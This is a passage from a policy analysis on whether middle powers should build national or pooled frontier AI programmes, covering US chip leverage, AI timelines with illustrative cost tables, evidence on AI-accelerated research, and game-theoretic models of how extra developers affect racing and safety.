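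Neither remedy is enough if Washington offers or threatens something outside AI. For Poland or South Korea, a security guarantee would outweigh any share in a laboratory. The American government has also begun to ask for exclusivity. Pax Silica, an American-led group for secure AI supply chains, already includes the EU, Japan and South Korea. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, that would rule out simultaneous membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a Chinese organisation, and the department may never send the letter, but the wording could also cover a joint laboratory in Europe.

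### American chips and the coercion shield

Every design in the table would run mainly on American-designed chips. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. The US government could therefore stop a joint programme by refusing export licences.

Leicht thinks a government that restricted its best models would quite likely also restrict the chips needed to make equivalent ones, though he sees some reasons why it might not. Nvidia wants as many customers as possible and has influence with the administration. Chips are also harder to present as dangerous than a model that writes attack code. Finally, many American officials wouldn't expect a European project to succeed, but this reason would no longer apply once the project began to succeed.

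He therefore proposes a "coercion shield". If the United States blocked chips for the project, all the members would restrict what the American chip supply chain needs from them, such as lithography machines and raw materials, plus memory chips if East Asian countries had joined. The threat would target Nvidia as much as the government, because Nvidia can't make its products without these inputs and would have a strong reason to lobby for chip exports to continue.

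This is more credible than most threats to use chokepoints, since the coalition would ask only for permission to keep buying something an American company wants to sell. Washington could agree without changing any domestic policy.

But the shield is weakest for the coalition that Leicht thinks most likely to form. Without Japan and South Korea, the shield would consist mainly of ASML and its European suppliers, and ASML makes a crucial part of its most advanced machines in San Diego. The Netherlands would carry most of the risk of retaliation for a shared project, so it would need the other members to promise compensation, which Leicht doesn't include in his budget.

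The shield would also use up the middle powers' best bargaining asset. Members couldn't use the same threat to demand access to American models, or to play the United States and China off against each other. If they carried out the threat, American companies would have a strong reason to develop replacements, which would weaken it in future. Leicht accepts this and calls the project an all-in bet.

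Brookings takes the opposite view, that members shouldn't present their chip industries as leverage at all, because that would provoke the confrontation they hope to avoid. It recommends preparing for American restrictions with stockpiles of chips, software that can move between suppliers and investment in other chipmakers. These measures suit its modest aim, since a stockpile can keep factories and hospitals running on existing models for years, but it can't supply a frontier developer that needs many more chips every year.

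### One country or several

| | Single-country programme | Pooled programme |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | One government can decide and start | Members must first agree on money, sites and leaders |
| Scale | Limited by one budget and one pool of researchers | Potentially several times larger |
| Control | The state chooses the goal and the users | Members must compromise, and one that leaves may lose access |
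| Secrecy | Fewer people and agencies know the methods | More governments to trust, with different foreign ties |

So far, single countries have moved faster than coalitions. South Korea chose its teams in 2025 and could compare four finished models in August 2026. The European initiative was announced in November 2025 and, on its current schedule, will start work about a year and a half later. Building on existing companies helped South Korea, and a coalition could do the same by funding existing developers in several countries instead of creating a new institution.

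The main advantage of pooling should be scale, but governments have not yet used it. South Korea alone plans to put $3.5 billion of public money into its frontier project, about three times the initial funding of a laboratory backed by seven states, three of them among the world's ten largest economies. Pooling raises the amount that countries could spend, but their actual spending depends on how important each government thinks the project is, and they can all easily treat a joint project as a second priority.

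On control, the choice between a national and a pooled programme depends on whom a government fears most. A coalition is harder for Washington to pressure than a single country, but each member depends on the others. After Britain left the EU, for example, it lost access to Galileo's encrypted service for governments and armed forces, which it had helped to pay for. A country that joins a pooled AI programme should settle in advance whether it can keep and run a copy of the latest model if it leaves.

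Abecassis and colleagues note that frontier developers protect their methods mainly as trade secrets, not with patents. A method is harder to keep secret when ten governments know it than when a single company does. Coalition members can reduce this problem by sharing only the base model and doing confidential work at home. The French army or the Canadian intelligence service could then train its own copy on secret data without showing the result to anyone else, and members would still share the cost of the base model, the most expensive part of development.

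## How AI timelines change the choice

An AI timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated capability, such as doing AI research without human help. Governments rarely publish one, but every AI budget depends on one. South Korea's frontier project starts in March 2027, Germany's innovation agency plans to help its winners raise money in autumn 2028, and the grants for Britain's two new university laboratories run until 2032. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how the company uses AI in its own research, gives March 2028 as the target date for an automated AI researcher. If OpenAI meets that target and the consequences are as large as it expects, most of these public programmes will finish too late to matter much, but nearly all of them will finish in time if progress is far slower.

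### Date, duration and premium

People who argue about AI timelines often mix up three quantities: how soon AI will transform military power and economic growth, how long a programme takes to produce something useful (including the time governments spend negotiating), and how large the frontier premium will be when the transformation comes. A government can be right about the first and still choose badly because it misjudged one of the others.

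Estimates of when advanced AI will arrive vary widely. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, writes that superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses people in every field, could arrive in three to five years if models keep improving predictably with size, data and compute. He adds that other researchers are more sceptical. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a 2026 call for research proposals, predicts that developers will probably reach a less demanding milestone, AI that can automate AI research, within a decade and perhaps much sooner. Each generation of AI could then design the next one faster, a process researchers call an intelligence explosion.

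Economists who study this possibility call growth explosive when it reaches about 30% a year, roughly ten times today's rate. If two economies start at the same size and one grows at 30% a year while the other grows at 3%, the faster one will be more than three times as large after five years. The slower-growing country would lose much of its influence before a typical research grant ended.

The change may be gradual, though. In a paper on international security, OpenAI observes that general technological advances have often shifted the balance of power more than particular weapons have. The marine chronometer, a clock that let sailors work out their longitude, was made for commercial navigation but also exposed distant countries to European navies. Such changes spread over years, so a country that is late may lose a lot but not everything.

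The length of a programme is easier to estimate, but governments tend to count only the technical work. Leicht expects his coalition project to take about two years from launch to its first frontier model. The European laboratory launched in December 2026 will have taken about a year and a half just to go from announcement to starting work. Foundational research can take much longer. Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto had public support for eight years before the contest that made neural networks famous.

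The frontier premium depends partly on how fast AI improves. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a model six months behind the frontier is 7 points behind. If progress were twice as fast, the same lag would put it 14 points behind.

A short delay in access would also leave countries further behind if AI progressed faster. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* reports that by late May 2026 restricted releases had given a small group of American firms a two-month head start. A later executive order gave the US government exclusive access to frontier models for up to 30 days before release. On Epoch AI's index, two months of progress adds a little over 2 points at the present speed, and would add about 7 if progress were three times as fast.

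### The chance of arriving in time

Short timelines make it more valuable for a country to have its own frontier AI, but harder to build it in time. The value rises partly because other countries become more likely to cut off access to their systems. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* describes how leaders who expect AI to bring a decisive military advantage will guard their best systems, even from countries that aren't their rivals. Allies could lose access even if those leaders are wrong about AI.

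The same urgency counts against slow programmes. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht complains that the EU's underfunded basic research would bear its "first fruits after American superintelligence has already been deployed". This criticism is fair only if superintelligence is near.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice depends on the timeline. Suppose AI becomes decisive for power and growth in 3, 8 or 20 years. Someone who expects short timelines gives these dates probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and someone who expects long timelines gives them 10%, 30% and 60%. A fallback model takes one year to build, a pooled frontier project four, and foundational research ten. A programme's chance of arriving in time is the total probability of the dates after it finishes.

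| Programme | Years needed | Ready before | Short timelines | Long timelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback model | 1 | All three dates | 100% | 100% |
| Pooled frontier project | 4 | Years 8 and 20 | 40% | 90% |
| Foundational research | 10 | Year 20 | 10% | 60% |

The two believers agree about the fallback and disagree most about the slower programmes. A government that gave both views equal weight would put the frontier project's chance at 65% and the research programme's at 35%.

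Delay can change these figures abruptly. If the members of the pooled project spent five years agreeing on a treaty, as CERN's founders did, the project would take nine years and its chances would fall to 10% and 60%, about the same as for basic research. If they finished in two and a half years instead of four, even the believer in short timelines would be certain it would arrive in time. Real probabilities are spread over many years, so the changes would be smoother, but a faster start would still help most when timelines are short.

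### Why arriving in time may not be worth the cost

A project that reaches the frontier in year 4 is no use in year 20 unless someone has paid to keep it at the frontier. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the frontier project costs $25 billion a year for four years and then $30 billion a year to keep up. The fallback costs $1 billion a year, including upgrades. Foundational research costs $100 million a year for ten years and has a one-in-twenty chance of producing something decisive. All spending stops on the decisive date.

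If that date is three years away, the frontier project will have cost $75 billion and produced nothing. If it is eight years away, the total cost is $220 billion, and if it is 20 years away, $580 billion. The expected cost is the average of these totals, weighted by the probability of each date. Dividing this by the chance of having a useful result in time gives the break-even value, which is how much that result must be worth to justify the programme.

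| Programme | Expected cost, short timelines | Expected cost, long timelines | Break-even value, short timelines | Break-even value, long timelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback model | $6.2 billion | $14.7 billion | $6.2 billion | $14.7 billion |
| Pooled frontier project | $169 billion | $422 billion | $423 billion | $468 billion |
| Foundational research | $0.5 billion | $0.9 billion | $104 billion | $29 billion |

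The frontier project is more than twice as likely to be ready in time if timelines are long, but it has to be worth slightly more to justify its cost, because its members may have to keep it going for another 16 years. Sales to customers would reduce that cost, perhaps by a lot. Still, someone who expects long timelines could accept that the project would almost certainly be ready and oppose it as a waste of money. Someone who expects short timelines could support it despite a 60% chance of failure, if a country without frontier AI stood to lose far more than $423 billion.

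The fallback may not be worth $6.2 billion, even though it is certain to arrive, because a national model may add very little if a good open-weight model is available when foreign access ends. The research programme costs the least, and under long timelines its break-even value is much lower than the frontier project's. But its results are the easiest for other countries to copy, so the country that paid for it might keep only a small part of the $29 billion.

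### The Carnegie matrix

In their October 2026 article for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy advise middle powers to plan around the speed of frontier progress and the size of the frontier premium. These two factors define four scenarios, each with its own best strategy.

| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
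| **Fast progress** | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

In Chokepoint World, one or a few companies use huge amounts of compute to make dramatic gains. They stop rivals from distilling their models and keep their methods secret. The United States continues to control chip exports, so its lead over China grows quickly. It then has the motive and the means to restrict access to the best systems. Allies might win access for some government agencies, but the public would get much less. Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise middle powers to hold a position in the AI supply chain, or some other point of interdependence, that makes Washington reluctant to cut them off. Leicht designed his $500 billion project for this kind of world, in which a frontier model is worth the most and hardest to build in time.

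Tiered Access combines slower progress with a large premium. The leaders stay well ahead, and they or their governments can decide which customers get the best models and when. Access agreements are especially valuable, and there is time to negotiate them. Chatham House recommends that states aligned with a superpower put in writing both their access guarantees and the conditions for suspending them, and keep enough expertise at home to leave if the terms get worse. Tiered Access also suits a pooled frontier project best, because the model would be worth having and the members would have time to build it, although they would have to keep paying for it for many years.

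In Transform or Die, progress is fast and cheap models are nearly as good as the best. Every country and its rivals can get powerful AI, so success depends on how quickly companies and public agencies change the way they work. Leicht's earlier essay, *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers*, fits this world well. He suggests that countries such as Germany and Japan automate their factories further, expand their energy supply and remove rules that stop companies from using their industrial data. He tells governments to "think in months, not decades". A national model would add little, but each country would need enough chips to run the models it downloaded.

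Adopt for Advantage, with slow progress and a small premium, is the least threatening world for a country without a frontier developer. Such a country has time for foundational research and for learning to use AI well, which is the race that Leicht and Ball think middle powers can win. In the "Plateau" scenario by the Centre for Future Generations, AI runs into technical limits, American investment stalls and Europe builds on open-source models small enough to run locally. Models in that scenario still fumble basic reasoning tasks in 2026. This turned out to be wrong, but progress could still slow later.

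In the matrix, the frontier premium matters as much as the timeline. A national frontier model is a poor investment if the premium is small, however fast AI progresses. If the premium is large, the speed of progress determines whether there is time to build the model.

Researchers disagree about which column of the table describes the world. oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs, argues that open models keep catching up with the leaders. It therefore sees two races, one between the United States and China to be first, and another in which other states need only AI good enough for their purposes, which they can get without building frontier models. In the cyber tests, the best closed models scored more than twice as high as Kimi K3, which is evidence for a larger premium in at least one field. Both could be true, because the premium could be large in cyber security and small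 in a tax office.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that the two variables aren't fully independent. If progress comes mainly from ever more compute, it may be fast and also favour the country with the most chips. The world could also move from one scenario to another, so a country that had spent ten years preparing for Adopt for Advantage might find itself in Chokepoint World with nothing to bargain with.

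They consider supply-chain chokepoints valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in the futures most dangerous for middle powers. Leicht makes a similar claim about strong industries that AI companies need, which would leave a country better off even if AI disappointed. A lithography company or a good machine-tool industry earns money whatever happens, whereas a frontier laboratory loses most of its value if the premium is small.

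In *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, the economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) disagrees with how Leicht would build leverage. She rejects the idea that frontier models are central to all economic value, and argues that tying Europe's industry to American laboratories would let those laboratories capture more of that value. If the premium from frontier models is small, as she implies, a manufacturer that gives an American company its production data in return for better models may be giving up more than it gets. Her objection is much weaker against chokepoints like lithography, because the Netherlands doesn't have to adopt an American model to keep ASML.

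### AI that speeds up AI research

Fast progress could come from AI itself. A developer with good AI agents can write code and run experiments faster, build a better model, and then use that model to speed up research further. METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict such automation would compress many years of progress into months.

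Greenblatt's formula for research progress, labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, can illustrate the effect on a latecomer with as many good researchers as the leader and a tenth of the compute. In this example, AI agents then multiply the leader's research labour by five, while weaker, rented agents multiply the latecomer's by three. Both multipliers are invented. The table measures progress in years at the leader's original pace.

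| | Leader's progress per year | Latecomer's progress per year | Gap grows each year by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has agents | 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Only the leader has agents | 2.4 | 0.35 | 2.1 |
| The latecomer rents weaker agents | 2.4 | 0.65 | 1.8 |

Renting agents makes the latecomer's own research 83% faster, so a programme without agents would be at a severe disadvantage. But the leader's advantage still grows almost three times as fast as it did before either side had agents. The latecomer can catch up only by adding compute, getting better agents or learning methods from the leader, and leading companies have become more secretive about their methods.

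The leader may gain less than this in practice. OpenAI expects its overall progress to lag behind its measures of agent use, because the work that is hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time. It also expects compute to become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks disappear. In the model, the leader would need more than three and a half times as much research labour to double its pace without extra chips. Compute would then matter even more for a latecomer, and a programme short of chips would find it harder to compensate with talent.

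Agents cost much less than chips, at least for now. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, according to the company's second *Research acceleration* report (2026). At that rate, the 3,150 or so employees in Leicht's plan would use about $1.9 billion of AI in 250 working days. His $3 billion for foreign agents would last about 19 months, nearly until he expects the project to have its own frontier model. The budget could run out sooner if use keeps rising, as OpenAI's median was only a little over $600 a day in mid-August.

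The greater risk is losing the agents altogether. An order like the one of June 2026 could cut off every researcher in the project on the same evening, and Leicht expects American companies to restrict the agents' use for building rival models anyway. A latecomer could switch to agents based on open-weight models, but it would then be trying to catch up with the leaders using tools from developers who are themselves behind. It should test beforehand how much the switch would slow its work.

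### Evidence on the pace of progress

OpenAI's September 2026 report is the most detailed public account of this kind of acceleration. The company announced in it that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the research organisation's agents were running for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Before June, they had run for fewer total hours than its people had worked. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025.

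The 3.1 figure is based on how long OpenAI's agents ran, and an agent can run all night without producing anything useful. Fortune (2026) therefore overstated the figure by describing it as more than three days of research output for every day of human work. The number of experiments is better evidence of output, though OpenAI's compute had also grown a lot.

People still did much of the difficult work. Over the previous six months, humans had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. In an essay published the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was nevertheless worried enough to call for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

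The November report showed more uneven results. In October, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. A latecomer with access to similar agents would need fewer people to watch its training runs but almost as many experienced engineers to build its systems.

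By contrast, Google DeepMind concluded in October that there had been no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International.

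These statements could both be true. If research gets harder as a field matures, a developer may need more and more help from AI just to keep improving at the same rate. AI could then be a major cause of the gains without speeding them up. DeepMind may also have seen a change between October and late November, but two months is a short time to notice one.

Epoch AI's index is closer to DeepMind's finding. The frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Models without this ability have improved by only 6 points a year. Reasoning models therefore greatly sped up progress, but the pace has been steady since. An index of public models would miss any acceleration in models that companies keep for themselves, and Anthropic is known to have a much better model than any it sells. METR's estimate that Anthropic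 was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier relied on inside information.

Progress in the length of tasks that AI can complete looks faster. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. In early 2026 a forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, calculated that this horizon was growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. The post treated the new rate as a sign that AI might match people at most intellectual work within about three years, but it also predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. By November the measure had become less dependable. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the capabilities relevant to AI research and development are also getting harder to measure.

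Most earlier forecasts underestimated AI progress, which is a reason to take short timelines seriously. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions. The public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

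Todd's results give governments that follow the cautious forecasters good reason to shorten their timelines. They are weaker evidence about when AI will transform national power and economic growth, because benchmark scores and company revenue can rise long before hospitals, armies or factories change much. Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress for only a short time, and a technical obstacle could lead them to overestimate it instead.

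The best-known scenarios are less precise than their titles suggest. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI 2027* that 2027 was their single most likely year for human-level AI when they published, but that their median estimates were somewhat later. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a plan rather than a prediction. In it, governments delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up. Under this plan, even the ten-year research programme in the earlier example would finish in time.

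The evidence points to AI research being automated much sooner than most government programmes assume, but it is inconclusive on whether progress is already speeding up. A middle power shouldn't base its whole budget on either a three-year or a 20-year timeline.

### Deciding before the date is known

Too much confidence in either fast or slow AI timelines is risky for a middle power. Georgetown Law's *Diffuse and Democratize* contrasts strategists who expect sudden breakthroughs, as in the race to build the atomic bomb, with those who expect gradual improvement and slow adoption, and warns that a policy based on only one of these views may waste scarce resources. A middle power that plans only for sudden breakthroughs could spend $500 billion on a laboratory it doesn't need, while one that plans only for gradual progress could have excellent research plans but no access to the AI its rivals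 use.

A government can reduce this risk by funding a programme in stages and paying for each stage only if the evidence still supports the programme. South Korea's elimination rounds and Germany's knockout competition already do this, but they test the teams more than they test whether the country needs the programme. Stages for a frontier project should test both.

Another invented example shows how much a stage can be worth. A frontier project costs $100 billion, and there is a 30% chance that the country will need it. The project is worth $250 billion if the country needs it and nothing otherwise. The country could commit all the money now, spend $5 billion on a year of preparation and then decide about the other $95 billion, or do nothing for a year and then decide about the full $100 billion. Waiting would delay the project by a year and reduce its value to $150 billion. After a year,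 there is an 80% chance that the evidence correctly indicates whether the country needs the project.

| Choice | Average gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Commit everything now | −$25 billion |
| Prepare for a year, then decide | +$19 billion |
| Wait a year, then decide | −$2 billion |

Preparation is the best option because it avoids the delay and most of the waste. But if the year's evidence were no better than a coin toss, the staged plan would lose $15 billion on average, and the country would do better not to start. Staged funding therefore depends on how well a government can judge what is happening inside the leading companies.

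The preparatory stage should cover the work that money can't speed up later. A coalition can negotiate its membership rules, find founders, get planning permission and apply for grid connections before it orders most of its chips. It can also train researchers on smaller models. If it never builds a frontier model, the sites and power connections can serve ordinary data centres, and the researchers can adapt or test foreign models.

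Chips keep some of their value too, because they can easily be used for something else. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons in August 2026, the computing power allocated to that class of model fell by 59% within a week, and other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. A state that gave up on training a frontier model could similarly use its chips to run open-weight ones. But newer chips soon make old ones less competitive, so it makes sense to buy the land and power early and most of the chips late.

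Some protections don't require a laboratory. Chatham House recommends that states reserve money and negotiate with alternative suppliers in advance, so that they can switch quickly if access is restricted. Forethought suggests that middle powers buy shares in frontier AI companies once those companies are publicly listed. The shares would gain value if American companies captured most of the benefits of AI, which is when a country without a frontier developer would most need the money. But owning shares wouldn't guarantee access to a model, and a hostile American government could freeze them.

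A government can also agree in advance on the conditions for releasing more money. Otherwise each new model or diplomatic dispute will restart the argument, and the ministry that wants the programme will always find a reason to continue.

| What happens | What it would justify |
|---|---|
| The best usable open-weight models fall more than a year behind, or stop appearing | A national or shared fallback model |
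| The United States withholds new models from allies for months at a time | The next stage of a pooled frontier project |
| Independent measures show progress speeding up sharply | Quick access agreements, and less money for slow attempts to catch up |
| Progress stalls for a year or more | More foundational research and wider adoption |

These signs may come late. The companies could be using much better models internally for months before outsiders learn of them, and METR already finds the relevant abilities harder to measure. OpenAI supports a legal requirement for companies to track their progress towards self-improving AI and publish the results. Such a rule would be more useful to other governments than to Washington, which can ask the companies directly. Until there is such a rule, a testing institute with good access may be the cheapest way for a middle power to improve its timing.

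Waiting has disadvantages that don't appear in any budget. Brookings thinks that middle powers are already late and that the gap in scale is still growing. Leicht expects American companies and officials to offer worse terms as AI becomes more important, so he would negotiate early. Foreign buyers may also buy good companies before a government decides it wants them. Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million. Many people saw the sale as a compliment to British AI at the time, but Chatham House now calls Britain's failure to keep DeepMind a major strategic loss.

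Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that Taiwan would be worse off today if it had waited for certainty before investing in semiconductors in the early 1980s. But people remember this investment, like South Korea's steel mill, because it succeeded, and it was in an industry where a company can keep its position for decades.

How much a country loses by waiting also depends on what it wants to build. It loses a lot by delaying a frontier project, which gets more expensive every year, but little by delaying a national fallback while good open-weight models are still available, provided it has already installed one of them.

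## Effects of additional frontier programmes on racing and safety

A frontier programme could be worth the money to the country that funds it and still make the world more dangerous. It would add a developer to a competition in which companies may already be moving faster than they can make their systems safe. It could also make the world safer by preventing a single company or government from controlling the most powerful AI. No race to superintelligence has yet finished, so both arguments rest mostly on simple mathematical models and on judgement.

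### How teams trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which *n* teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When *μ* is small, a team can easily make up for low capability by taking fewer precautions, but when *μ* is large, capability usually decides the race.

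A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* becomes more likely to win by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing to a rival, so it gains *εse*/*μ* on average. The cost is a greater chance of disaster in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway, which comes to *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

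*s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

If this is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Adding teams reduces safety because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose from building an unsafe system, while it still gains as much from a little extra speed.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 2 and *e* is 1:

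| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams make the race safer, however, if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. When the importance of skill, *μ*, is 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%. Only weak teams then cut corners on safety, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

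Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, which favours a pooled programme over several national attempts at the frontier. But if none of its members would have tried alone, the pooled programme adds a team to the race.

### Why a distant follower is different

The model draws every team's capability from the same range, so a newcomer is as likely to lead as any other team. This is plainly wrong for a programme with a small fraction of the leaders' chips.

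When every team knows all the capabilities, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*. If the leader's capability is 2, the second team's is 1.6 and *e* is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60%. Adding a third team with a capability of 1 changes nothing, but adding one with a capability of 1.8 halves the lead and raises the risk to 80%. By this reasoning, a project that aims to match the Chinese open models, like South Korea's, would hardly affect the leaders, while one that succeeded in matching the leaders, as Leicht proposes, could affect them a lot.

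Uncertainty about the technology weakens this reassurance. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a contest between a frontrunner and a laggard in which the laggard's chance of winning depends on the gap between them relative to technological uncertainty. If neither side hurries, the laggard wins 27% of the time when the gap equals the uncertainty and 5% of the time when the gap is three times as large. A leader that thinks a new method could change the rankings therefore has some reason to worry even about a distant follower.

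Real developers also release models repeatedly instead of racing to a single finish, and they respond to competitors that trail them. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. This suggests that a follower can change a leader's schedule, though it is only one remark and doesn't show that anyone skipped a safety test.

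A follower might also take more risks itself. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race game in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. The unsafe choice also gave a larger immediate payoff but increased the player's own risk of a setback at the end. Players tended to choose it more often when they were behind and after their opponent had chosen it.

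These results come from exploratory analysis. The researchers had planned to test for effects of the level of risk and of players' attitudes to risk, but found neither. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about governments, though a minister who has spent $50 billion and is still behind might feel the same temptation.

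Most models of the AI race leave out middle powers. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, assumes two equal players, which it compares to the United States and China. It acknowledges that smaller states may also take part.

### How more programmes could add danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a more recent model that links the number of developers to the speed of the whole industry. Each company decides how much of its compute to spend on making its AI more capable, and hopes to win a commercial prize by finishing early. A catastrophe at any company ruins them all, but each company counts only its own loss when it decides to speed up.

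In Gan's main example, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. A shared limit on research would stretch the period to 69 months and reduce the chance to 4.1%. If the companies kept racing but each had to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the chance would still be 53.6%. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and treats it as the top of a range, so the comparison between policies is more informative than the percentages.

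Adding companies makes each one willing to accept more danger for the same gain in speed. In the cases Gan calculates, total risk rises even when each company responds by doing less research.

A follower should add less risk than a leader if it can use what the leaders have learned about safety. In Gan's example, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by about 64%. A programme that reached a given level a year after the leaders would benefit from that reduction, but only if the leaders had shared all their safety research and the programme took the time to apply it.

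Racing also leaves less time for such research, because researchers have fewer months to study each generation of AI before the next one arrives (*Against racing to AGI*, 2025). Fierce competition also encourages developers to move people and AI agents from safety work to capabilities work.

Another danger is the theft of model weights. Abecassis and colleagues note that the best closed models have reportedly passed the national-security thresholds at which developers must protect the weights with strong security. Every additional developer of such a model gives thieves another target. If each developer had a 5% chance a year of losing its weights, an invented figure, the yearly chance of at least one theft would rise from 14% with three developers to 19% with four. A new laboratory with staff and sites in several countries might be easier to steal from than an established company. A national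 model weaker than Kimi K3 would add almost nothing to this danger, because anyone can already download Kimi K3.

More developers could also make it harder to agree on limits. On 29 September 2026, Nvidia and five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, so in Gan's model it wouldn't slow them down. A company that slows down alone also achieves much less in the model than a rule that binds everyone, because its rivals only partly follow. Such a rule would have to cover any new European or Korean frontier developer, and that developer's government would have to agree to it.

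*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) describes a more violent possibility, arms races in which each side tries to damage the other's data centres, electricity or water supply. Its model is a diagram of causes and effects without numbers, and it assumes that states come to treat AI as an instrument of national power. The paper cites Iran's drone attacks on data centres as an example. A middle power that trained its models at one or two sites would be more exposed to such attacks than the United States.

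### How they could reduce it

The strongest argument for more programmes is that they could help prevent a concentration of power. The Astralis Foundation warns that even if people keep control of advanced AI, the company, state or small group in charge could become too powerful for anyone else to check. It expects AI to be safer if a wider range of democracies shapes its development.

Such a concentration of power could be unusually hard to reverse. Longview's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* says authoritarian rule usually ends when leaders die, foreign powers intervene or citizens rebel. A global regime with much better AI than everyone else might resist all of these. Forethought adds that if the United States dominated the world and its political system then failed, the failure would be global. Strong middle powers would offer alternative democracies and ways of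 governing, and would press Washington to slow down reckless development. But Forethought also lists disadvantages of having several strong powers, such as a greater risk of war, more extreme competition, and more difficulty controlling biological weapons and other technologies that favour the attacker.

The argument that new programmes would reduce the concentration of power conflicts with the argument that programmes far behind the leaders wouldn't speed up the race. A programme too weak to hurry the leaders probably couldn't limit their power either. If it came close enough to be a real check on them, it would also reduce their lead and tempt them to cut corners on safety. How someone weighs these effects depends largely on whether they are more afraid of humans losing control of AI or of a few people controlling it.

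Abecassis and colleagues argue that a joint programme could behave better than a company because it wouldn't have to seek short-term profit or market share. They also hope that its reputation for responsibility would attract researchers and force other developers to compete on safety. This could happen, since some researchers care how their employer behaves. But governments have their own pressures. A coalition that builds AI because it fears American domination has high enmity in the race model's terms, even if it never sells anything. Leicht's project would also need customers once its initial funding ran out.

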